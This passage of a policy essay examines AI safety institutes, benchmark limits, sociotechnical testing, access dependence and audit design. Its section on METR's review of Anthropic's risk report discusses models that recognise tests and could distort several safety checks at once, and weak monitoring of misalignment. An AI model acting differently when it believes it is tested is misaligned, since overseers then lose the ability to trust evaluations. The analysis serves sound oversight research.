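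More recent evidence suggests that narrow coverage is still common. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and found that 81% tested only for known risks defined in advance. Only 34% documented their blind spots, and 79% relied mainly or entirely on a simple rate, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refused. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for where they drew the lines.

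Yu and colleagues also show why a refusal rate alone is a poor measure of harm in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, refused similar shares of test requests about self-harm (97.8%) and those involving hate or toxicity (95.1%), but the second kind was almost three times as common in a collection of real conversations. Multiplying each failure rate by how often such requests occur gives about 1 harmful answer per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate or toxicity. These figures don't account for severity, and one bad answer about self-harm could do more damage than many hateful ones.

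The review suggests that warnings are often missing when designers first describe a benchmark. It covers published benchmarks, so it doesn't show how well the institutes' private tests or red teaming perform. In a pilot study of ten papers on making AI behave as intended, Navaie found researchers more candid. Nine papers discussed their limitations in some substance, although none cited an independent check of its main claim. One person coded all ten papers, so the figures are rough.

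### Agreement with a conclusion is not approval of the evidence

An evaluator can also agree with a developer's conclusion but think that the developer has not supported it, and a short summary may mention only the agreement. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report is an example. METR is a nonprofit, not a government institute, but people could misread an institute's findings the same way.

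One of the eight claims in Anthropic's argument about misalignment is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four lines of evidence, but concludes from each one only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger wording comes from combining them. Combining them is reasonable if the four can fail independently, but the result would be much weaker if a model that recognised tests could distort several of them at once. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models' awareness of being tested "may be more prevalent than we believe".

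Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low in July. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

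The headline "METR agrees that the risk is low" would be accurate, but it would leave out the reason, which matters a great deal for the next model. If a model is safe because its developer trained it well, the same training may help make its successor safe, but safety that depends on a model being unable to do much damage won't last as models become more capable.

METR's review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The terms allowed Anthropic to veto publication or remove any part of the review, but it did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments, and the published review included sharp criticism.

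METR had criticised Anthropic's reasoning before. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but said several supporting claims were weak without more analysis. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claims about models that automate AI research and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so an outside review can lead a company to correct its claims. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

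A short summary can still include the criticism. For example, a heading in the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reads "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

### Who gains from an overread result, and who could correct it?

The worries about access and narrow tests both apply when someone presents a limited result as proof of safety. The developer gains most directly, because customers think a government has checked its product. Ministers who want people to adopt AI gain public confidence, and a buyer gains a defence if something goes wrong. The institute may also gain, because people who overestimate what its tests show will think it more important. The patients and benefit claimants who bear the risk usually don't know what the test covered.

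The institute knows the limits of its test better than anyone outside the developer, so it is in the best position to correct a misleading claim. A general disclaimer carries little risk, but if the institute says publicly that a particular company has exaggerated a result, it could lose that company's goodwill, and perhaps its own minister's. Depending on companies for access can therefore create false assurance even if the institute has tested a model carefully and published everything it found.

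In the earlier invented example, continued access to a company's models was worth 50 fixed flaws. Publicly correcting a misleading press release would fix no flaw in the model. If staff thought a correction did as much good as one fix, they would issue it only if they put the chance of losing access below 2%, compared with 8% for the critical report. Quietly asking the company to change the wording before publication would be much less likely to endanger access, but outsiders would never know whether the institute had asked.

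AISI has shown some willingness to discourage flattering interpretations of its results. For example, it reported that newer Claude models behaved better, but that their outputs also more often included statements that they were in a test. The American centre has had less chance to do this since the White House restricted its publications, leaving readers with few of its results to compare with a company's claims.

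Outside evaluators could also correct developers, but they need access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it relies on the company's cooperation. The terms of access have improved since the review of the misalignment claims. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received employee-level access in October 2026 and can publish without prior approval, although Anthropic may still make limited redactions.

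In November, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that AI development there, as measured by test scores, was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. The company said it wanted to prevent confidential information from helping other developers move faster.

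METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers that evidence was missing. Its findings were alarming, so the redactions did not obviously serve to make Anthropic look safe. But the redactions prevented outsiders from checking whether METR had interpreted the evidence correctly, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

A critic also needs a claim precise enough to dispute. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about safety that anyone can cleanly verify or disprove (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Anthropic's eight numbered claims are structured, but their terms "low" and "very unlikely" have no agreed numerical meaning. If a developer said that an institute's test covered 30% of the routes to a particular harm, rather than only that the institute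 had tested the model, other experts would have a figure to challenge.

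## What would testing a system in use involve, and whose job is it?

Testers could cover more of the ways a system can cause harm by studying its users and the organisations around them, as well as the model. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at the AI developer Google DeepMind, proposes three layers of safety evaluation, each covering more of the setting than the last.

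The capability layer covers what an AI system and its parts do on their own, and most question sets and agent tasks test this layer. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system, including whether it works better for some people than for others. The systemic impact layer covers effects on larger systems, such as a hospital, a job market or the water supply near a data centre. Testers can work on all three layers at once, and Weidinger and colleagues want them to measure the same risk at each.

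A hypothetical example shows what each layer adds. A hospital gives patients an AI assistant to use on their phones after they go home from an operation. They message it about their symptoms, and it reassures them, books a call with a nurse or tells them to come in. Its worst mistake would be to reassure someone whose wound infection is spreading.

At the capability layer, testers give the assistant several hundred written cases, in English and in other languages, and count how often it picks the right response. At the human interaction layer, testers ask people to describe the symptoms in their own words and see whether those people mention the fever, understand the reply and act on it. They also look at whether nurses stop checking an assistant that is usually right. At the systemic layer, the hospital tries the assistant on a few wards and finds out whether infections are treated sooner,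 nurses have more or less work, and patients who write poor English get worse care.

Weidinger and colleagues insist on testing with real people at the human interaction layer, because they consider methods for simulating users too immature to rely on. In Bean and colleagues' medical study, simulated patients predicted real people's results badly, which supports this view.

Tests beyond the capability layer were rare in 2023. Weidinger and colleagues (Google DeepMind, 2023) collected every safety evaluation of generative AI they knew of and found that 85.6% dealt with capability, 9.1% with human interaction and 5.3% with systemic impact. The collection is three years old and may be incomplete, but a few missed studies could not explain so large an imbalance.

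### One programme with three kinds of test

NIST, which houses the American centre, has tried to combine several kinds of test in a separate programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Five organisations submitted seven AI applications for its pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). Each application attempted at least one of three harmless tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals or planning trips. Spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information, meal planning for risks of personalisation such as harmful bias, and trip planning for confidently stated false information.

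NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) gives each kind of test a different purpose. Model testing checks whether an application can do what its developer claims. Testers sent each application a fixed list of prompts. The meal planner's list had eight, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including requests on behalf of a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and someone with coeliac disease, and a request for the food "the more raw, the better".

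In red teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules. An application could fail by revealing something forbidden or withholding something allowed. The hospital's assistant, for example, would fail if it disclosed another patient's records or refused to explain how to change a dressing.

Field testing covered regular use. Testers got a goal, such as planning a meal that suited their own diet, and chatted with the application for as long as they liked. Afterwards they rated its helpfulness and accuracy and said how likely they were to cook the meal.

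Seven annotators then assessed 508 conversations from the three kinds of test. NIST combined their judgements with the testers' own ratings into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk that the application does not do its job properly. NIST (2025) published these examples:

| | Trip planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
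| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing, annotators' view | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, users' view | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Field testing, combined | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, since each describes a different application doing a different task, but comparing results within a column is useful. Model testing alone would have made the trip planner look much less risky than field testing did, and the meal planner much riskier. The meal planner's bad score may be partly due to test prompts that asked for raw hamburgers, which few people planning their own dinner would request. So field testing can also correct model tests that overstate risk.

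Users and annotators also disagreed. Users saw less risk in the trip and meal planners, and more in the television guide. The combined field score averages the two views, which could hide a serious problem in a hospital. If patients like an assistant that gives them bad advice, their good ratings will lower its risk score.

The annotators also had trouble judging whether an application had broken its rules, and could not tell in 111 of the 741 assessments (15%) where they had to decide. These rules were about television plots and recipes, and rules about medical advice would be harder to apply.

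ARIA has been slow and has had few people to run it. Technical.ly reported that about 20 people would contribute, none of them full-time. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* scheduled the pilot for late 2024 and a first full evaluation for spring 2025, but the pilot's report came out only in November 2025. NIST also did not publish the results of a two-day ARIA event in October 2024, where around 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break leading AI systems. The reason was reportedly political pressure, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

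The ARIA programme still exists, but NIST now presents it mainly as a set of resources for organisations to evaluate their own systems, as in a March presentation (NIST, 2026). In August NIST released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own tests of an AI system's real-world effects. In September it published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations. From the start, NIST ruled out using ARIA for oversight or certification.

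### Choosing which uses to test

ARIA's staff invented their three tasks, but testers can instead ask people who work with AI what they use it for. Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, tried this with 17 experts from the American financial industry. The experts used a worksheet to describe the use, the sector, the users, the intended outcomes, the likely good and bad effects, and the measures of success. The worksheet separated direct users, such as loan officers, from indirect ones, such as loan applicants.

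The experts suggested six uses, including writing credit memos and reporting suspicious transactions. The researchers then used a language model to expand these uses, in three steps, into 107 detailed scenarios for testers, and they checked the output after every step.

This takes little time, since a meeting with each organisation's experts typically took an hour. But the answers depend on who attends. Every use that the experts named was internal to their companies, although they stressed that the industry "can't get it wrong" with customers. They tended to pick uses that promised large gains in productivity, and no loan applicant took part. Choong and colleagues have a checklist for judging whether a scenario is good enough to use, but they have not yet formally tested it with experts.

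At the hospital, a nurse filling in the worksheet might mention that relatives often type messages for patients who are too ill, which a programmer probably wouldn't think of. A manager might list shorter phone queues as the measure of success and forget the patients who never send a message. The hospital would need to ask patients as well as staff, or it would be testing the product against its own priorities.

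### Watching a product after release

Some problems appear only when thousands of people use a product, or when its developer changes the model. In 2025 the American centre held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release, with about 200 outside experts and officials from more than ten federal agencies. Its staff also reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, sort the work into six categories, which would give the hospital these questions:

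| Category | Question about the assistant |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still recognise infections after an update? |
| Operations | Does it answer at three in the morning? |
| Human factors | Do patients understand and follow its advice? |
| Security | Can an outsider get at patients' messages? |
| Compliance | Does it meet the law on health data? |
| Large-scale impacts | Are patients better off overall? |

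Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the papers. Rao and colleagues think this could mean researchers have neglected the subject.

The report found no trusted standards for monitoring and listed many obstacles to it. Reading patients' conversations would reveal mistakes but invade their privacy. A developer may not know how people use its model unless the company that built a product with it tells them, and that company may have promised its customers confidentiality. Monitoring also costs money, and the people who can do it are hard to hire. Four of the report's eight authors had left NIST by the time it came out.

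Incident reporting, which covers cases where an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm, also has problems. Public databases each use their own criteria, and one workshop participant complained that they depend heavily on news coverage. Another participant did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

Suppose the assistant reassures a patient with a spreading infection, and three days later an ambulance takes her to a different hospital. The doctors there treat the infection and may never hear about the assistant. If the first hospital finds out, it has to work out whether the fault lay in the model, the supplier's instructions to it or the patient's description, and then whom to tell. Even a complete list of such cases would not show how dangerous the assistant is unless we also knew how many patients used it and what would have happened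 to them without it.

In the British institute's founding paper, the UK government suggested that the institute could support a clear process for academics and the public to report harms from AI systems in use.

### What it would cost

Tests of a system in use vary widely in size. Suppose the assistant recognises 90% of infections when a nurse writes up the case, and the testers want to know whether this drops to 70% when patients write their own messages. With about 60 cases of each kind, the testers would have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual level of statistical significance. Volunteers could act out the cases, and the work might take a few weeks.

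Finding out whether real patients are better off takes far longer. Suppose that without the assistant, 2% of patients get treatment for a serious complication too late, and the hospital hopes to reduce this to 1.5%. For the same chance of detecting the improvement, testers would need about 10,800 patients with the assistant and as many without it. A hospital that sends home 500 surgical patients a month would take more than three and a half years, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times. Ten such hospitals together could finish in just over four months.

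An institute with a few weeks before a launch could therefore run many tests of human interaction, but hardly any of systemic impact. Tests of systemic impact need a gradual release, such as the pilot on a few wards, and someone who can get ten hospitals to follow the same plan.

Some effects can't be measured even then. Choong and colleagues give the example of banks' reports of suspicious transactions, which are hard to connect with what the police eventually do about them. A school would also find it hard to connect an AI tutor with what pupils still know years later.

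### Is broader testing less rigorous?

A study of patients and nurses can be as rigorous as a test of whether a model can break into a network, though people who run such tests may regard it as less so. The Kenyan researchers ran a randomised trial, which is a stricter way of finding out what a tool does than asking a model questions. AISI's persuasion experiments had control groups, and both projects required a good deal of statistics.

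Narrow technical tests can also fail to measure what they are meant to. Weidinger and colleagues cite a study of tests for harmful stereotypes, which measured how strongly models associated certain pairs of words. Some pairs were innocuous, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", so even a precise score would be weak evidence about harmful stereotypes.

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that different questions need different methods. The paper uses "first-order" for an AI system's immediate output and "second-order" for the longer-term results of its use. A benchmark can measure how often the hospital's assistant gives the right answer, which is first-order, but researchers have to observe care to learn whether the assistant improves it, which is second-order. Reva Schwartz was also the first author of ARIA's pilot plan, and five of the co-authors work at Britain's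 National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the country's measurement standards.

This position paper offers arguments and no new data, and it acknowledges that field studies have weaknesses too. Many published results in the social and behavioural sciences failed to replicate, and researchers responded with remedies such as registering their plans before collecting data. A test in a sealed computer environment is easier to repeat exactly than a trial on a hospital ward, where staff change and infections rise in winter. People who test systems in use give up some control over conditions in return for evidence about the people they want to learn about.

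However, not all existing programmes are rigorous. ARIA's scores depend on choices such as averaging users' opinions with annotators' judgements, and NIST is still working on how to express the scores' uncertainty. Comparing two medical products would require a much better index.

### Should the institutes do it?

Even a government that wanted all this testing might not want its AI safety institute to do it. In the British institute's founding paper, the UK government argued that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security", because these require very sensitive knowledge. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a nerve agent, a tester has to know which details matter, and states keep those secret. Testing the hospital's assistant requires no secret knowledge, and a health regulator knows far more about wards than a specialist in hacking does.

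AISI's size is another reason for it to specialise. If its present staff also had to cover hospitals, schools, benefits offices and courts, they might do all of them badly. Araujo and colleagues' defence of the institutes is consistent with this, because it relies on other agencies to regulate.

Secrecy is a good reason for governments to run some security tests, but not a reason for an institute to run no other kind. Even on security, outsiders have useful knowledge. The American centre, for example, can get access to private benchmarks through agreements with organisations such as SecureBio and RAND. AISI's founding paper included plans for both security tests and tests of societal impact. It gave AISI the task of developing "sociotechnical infrastructure" and suggested tests for the "diffuse and hard-to-measure effects" of AI on society, which would build on work by the Ada Lovelace Institute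 and others. Much of that has been outside AISI's focus since its remit narrowed in 2025.

Critics urged the American institute to widen its remit at a meeting on 13 September 2024, described in the Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024). The 15 organisations present included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the National Fair Housing Alliance and RAND. Participants accepted that security risks could have far-reaching effects, but wanted the institute to deal with present harms too, such as biased language models or AI failures in the water supply. They asked for tests of both models and the settings in which people use them, and for a shared system of incident reports that independent researchers could analyse.

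Participants also wanted anthropologists and linguists among the testers, partly for security reasons. Someone who knows a less widely used language well may notice that a model misreads it in ways that let people get round its safeguards. The summary doesn't attach names to opinions, so readers can't tell how many participants held each one. The hosts had also invited people likely to favour a broad approach.

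The critics' deeper worry is that if official safety tests cover only hacking, weapons and loss of control, legislators and buyers may come to define a safe model as one that passes them. Patients and benefit claimants have less influence over what gets tested than developers, who already measure these dangers, and security agencies, who already fear them. AISI's change of name from "Safety" to "Security" slightly reduces the confusion but does not help patients.

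Critics also doubt that sector regulators can do the rest. A health regulator may see the finished assistant but not the model before its release, and may not hear when the developer updates it. It may have no authority over a general chatbot that isn't sold as a medical product, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. Critics also question regulators' skills, but this objection is less convincing in medicine. Medical regulators may know little about language models, but they have decades of experience judging clinical trials, which most AI testers lack. Regulators of schools or housing have less relevant experience.

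In the United States, an institute seems to have specialised without anyone making sure that others do the remaining work. In NIST's presentation of March 2026, the centre's evaluations covered general capabilities, national security, Chinese models and the security of AI agents, while ARIA sat in a different part of NIST. ARIA has recently produced guidance, which leaves the testing to organisations such as the hospital and its supplier, and both want the product to succeed. The centre was also preparing discussions on health, finance and education, but their stated subject was barriers to AI adoption. They may still uncover useful examples of failure, since NIST also asked about unsuccessful adoption. Britain seems to have a similar gap. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in May that public services might adopt AI faster than anyone can evaluate it.

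The critics have good evidence that specialisation has left important work undone, but much weaker evidence that the institutes are the best bodies to do it. A health regulator could organise the trial of the hospital's assistant in ten hospitals and decide what counts as acceptable care. An institute could tell the regulator what tests of the model had shown. It could also keep a small team for experiments on how people use models, because a finding that users leave out important facts matters as much in a benefits office as in a hospital. AISI's persuasion research shows that an institute can do such work well. But AISI shares its most sensitive findings only with certain agencies and companies, so this arrangement would fail if the health regulator were not one of them.

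## How could an institute keep its access without depending on goodwill?

British ministers negotiated in autumn 2026 to keep AISI's early access to American models. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that the talks had run from a royal gathering of AI developers in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. The talks seem to have worked, and *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption in access at 17 days. But ministers can hardly negotiate every time a company finishes a model. Reformers want to put the arrangement into law, and their proposals would remove different kinds of influence.

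### What each remedy would fix

In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a law that would make companies give AISI and other regulators access to their models, training data and documentation. Companies would have to comply to operate in Britain, a market of nearly 70 million people. Under this law, a developer could no longer punish a critical report by withholding its next model. It could still offer fewer technical calls or reply slowly, but in the earlier example, these smaller reprisals would have to be far more likely than a complete loss of access to justify staying silent.

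A right to documents would also reduce the developer's control over information, but testers have to know what to ask for. They often learn this from the company's staff, who may be afraid to talk. According to CNBC (2026), OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, and two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Either way, a right of access would work better alongside legal protection for whistleblowers.

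The Ada Lovelace Institute also wants AISI and other regulators to be able to block a release, and argues that testing is meaningful only with that power. That goes too far, since developers have fixed flaws that AISI found even though they faced no threat of a ban. The power matters when a developer disagrees with the testers and wants to launch anyway. But it would also give companies a much stronger reason to influence the testers, who could delay their products. That would expose AISI to the traditional form of capture, which an institute without powers mostly avoids.

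One option is to give regulatory power to a separate body. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) recommends that AISI become independent by law but not a regulator, because it would lose the industry's trust if it regulated. The paper also recommends that AISI share information with regulators, partly so that they can act against developers who break their safety commitments. Developers would know that anything they told AISI might reach a regulator, so the separation would preserve less trust than the paper suggests.

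Legal independence would mainly protect an institute from pressure from ministers, and would not make a company hand over a model. Without it, a government can rename an institute, narrow its remit or move it whenever it likes. In 2025 ministers renamed AISI and narrowed its remit, and the science department that housed it no longer exists. The Tony Blair Institute warns that an earlier British body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, was supposed to become independent but never did, and was less effective as a result. A director with a fixed term and a remit set by Parliament could resist a minister who wanted a report delayed.

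A levy on developers could protect an institute from budget cuts. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimates that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, compared with AISI's £66 million, and notes that drug and finance companies already pay for their own regulation. But if five developers each paid £20 million directly to the safety institute, any one of them could put a fifth of its budget at risk by threatening to leave Britain. Parliament could avoid this by setting the budget first and using the levy only to repay the Treasury.

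Fixed publication rules would deal most directly with the temptation to stay silent. For example, an institute could be required to publish a summary of every test within 30 days of a model's release, and an outside reviewer would have to approve anything the institute removed for security. A company could not then treat a critical report as a hostile choice, because the rule would have required the institute to publish it. The rule would also stop an institute from publishing its results on Chinese models but not American ones. However, developers might refuse access on these terms, so the rule would be much safer if the institute also had a legal right to test.

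Limits on shareholdings and staff moves would reduce the influence of future jobs, but they could put off the people an institute most needs. A paid waiting period would be a fairly cheap compromise. If 15 of AISI's technical staff left for developers each year and first had to wait six months on full pay, this would cost about £1.1 million, or less than 2% of AISI's budget, even if they all earned £145,000.

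Such rules can't remove every tie in a small field. Paul Christiano, who led AI safety at the American centre, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in 2026. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that he is married to one of the lead outside investigators of an OpenAI security incident. METR, which took part in the investigation, said he joined the board after the investigation had ended. Publishing such ties would at least let readers judge them.

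None of these remedies determines what an institute tests for. An independent, well-funded body with access to every model could still copy its list of dangers from the developers. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes that AISI work with sector regulators, who know about different harms. In August 2025 it also asked who would decide what "safe AI" means in any new British law, as MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025) reported.

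### How far British law has got

AISI still had no legal right to test a model in early December 2026. In January 2025 the government had promised to consult soon on binding rules for developers of the most powerful models and to give AISI a legal basis, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported in September 2026 that the expected AI bill had yet to appear.

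Narayan offered smaller steps in the October statement. The government would consider amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, so that organisations would report near misses and officials could learn from AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that there was "no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

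A week later the government tabled an amendment to the bill, and commentators disagreed about what it would do. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refused. Miller, writing in *Cyber security* after MPs had debated the bill, described a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example, the minister said he might have to reply in writing.

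Miller's narrower reading fits what came next. In early December the BBC asked Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, whether the law could force developers to allow independent testing. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reported that he argued Britain might then lose access to the most advanced models. He would probably not have argued against such a power if the government thought it was about to get one. Ministers also have to write detailed regulations and consult the industry before the amendment has much effect, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

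Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants far more. Its September report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called for legislation, partly because the law lets powerful developers pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The committee also wanted a single AI regulator and pointed out that existing regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor prevent their release, according to Wired-Gov's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*.

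In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of a right to test models. It recommended a new bill and a regulator separate from AISI. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains that AISI would supply evidence, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and the regulator could delay or prohibit a release. The regulator could also pause dangerous training, which matters because some recent incidents happened before any release.

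### When drug companies paid for faster reviews

American drug regulation already combines several of these remedies. A company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the reviews. In return, the FDA accepted target dates for its decisions. Patients had been waiting a long time for useful drugs, so both sides had good reasons to want quicker reviews.

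Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs approved in the two months before a review deadline with drugs approved at other times. Drugs approved just before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Withdrawals are rare, so the first estimate is very uncertain, with a margin of error from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed the data, but in 2012 Carpenter and three colleagues again linked approvals just before a deadline with more safety problems.

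The overall record looks much less alarming. The US General Accounting Office's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) found that companies had withdrawn 3.1% of new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees began, and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. These findings are compatible, since deadlines may have led to some hasty approvals while the extra money paid for more staff and better reviews of other drugs.

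Companies pay the fee whether the decision comes early or late, so the fee alone cannot explain why problems were more common just before a deadline. The studies are therefore much better evidence about the risks of deadlines than about the risks of industry funding in general. Suppose a law gives an AI institute 30 days to test a model, and on day 27 the testers see something they can't explain. If the institute's next budget depends on meeting its deadlines, the testers will be tempted to describe the finding as minor. The law could instead let them extend the test and keep the institute's budget from depending on speed.

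Until 2002, the FDA also could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale. A levy that paid only for tests before launch would likewise leave an AI institute little money to study how people use a model afterwards.

### When Boeing's engineers acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have kept the Boeing 737 MAX out of service, but it certified the aircraft, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA lets manufacturers' own engineers do much of the checking on its behalf. It once appointed these engineers individually, but under an arrangement Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose them and they reported to its managers.

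The House transportation committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the flight-control software later involved in both crashes activated by mistake. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Some of the engineers who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of such engineers who replied said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists.

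The crashes show that a legal power can be of little use if the people who gather the evidence answer to the company and the regulator doesn't know what they have left out. They don't show that delegation always fails, since the FAA had delegated checks for decades while flying became extremely safe. Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA a say in who could act on its behalf.

AISI is in a better position than the FAA was because its own staff run its tests. The auditors and evaluators whom AI companies have begun to hire are a closer comparison.

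### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger legal powers than either institute. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It pays for its own tests and chooses the testers. But it must protect trade secrets, and the Act does not require it to publish its findings.

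The Act also doesn't require the office to approve a model before release. According to ITPro's *Reports*, Narayan said in August that only Britain and the United States had access to the most advanced models before launch. The minister had an obvious reason to praise the British system, but if he was right, the EU's right to test did not give it routine early access, which Britain had without any such right.

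In the United States, audits by private firms are spreading faster than government testing. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that Illinois had become the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. On 29 September, technology companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump, who called it "morally binding". Reuters reported in December that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will pick their auditors before the standards are set.

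Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers evaluators who work inside the company, where they could see how staff use a model and ask about problems that a week of outside testing would miss. Anthropic is paying for people from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test its safeguards and its models' behaviour. In a blog post that CNBC quotes, the company said there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law requiring evaluators inside the leading companies.

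| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests | British government | British government, if the developer consents | AISI, under terms that are mostly private |
| EU AI Office | EU | European Commission | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | Depends on the detailed rules |
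| White House accord | The developer | The developer | Depends on the contract |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No settled standard |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Agreed between them | METR, after limited redactions by Anthropic |

Companies of every kind pay for audits of their accounts, and paying an auditor doesn't have to mean buying a good result. But there is good experimental evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central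 fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a model might deceive its users. Still, AI audits could copy the whole arrangement, with a central fund, assigned evaluators and occasional repeat tests.

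Fathom, an American policy nonprofit, wants governments to license private bodies to verify that AI companies meet safety criteria. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, has signed two laws along these lines, and a bill in Congress contains a similar plan. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their customers. Licensing lets the government remove the worst evaluators, but if developers can choose among the rest, they may all go to the most lenient.

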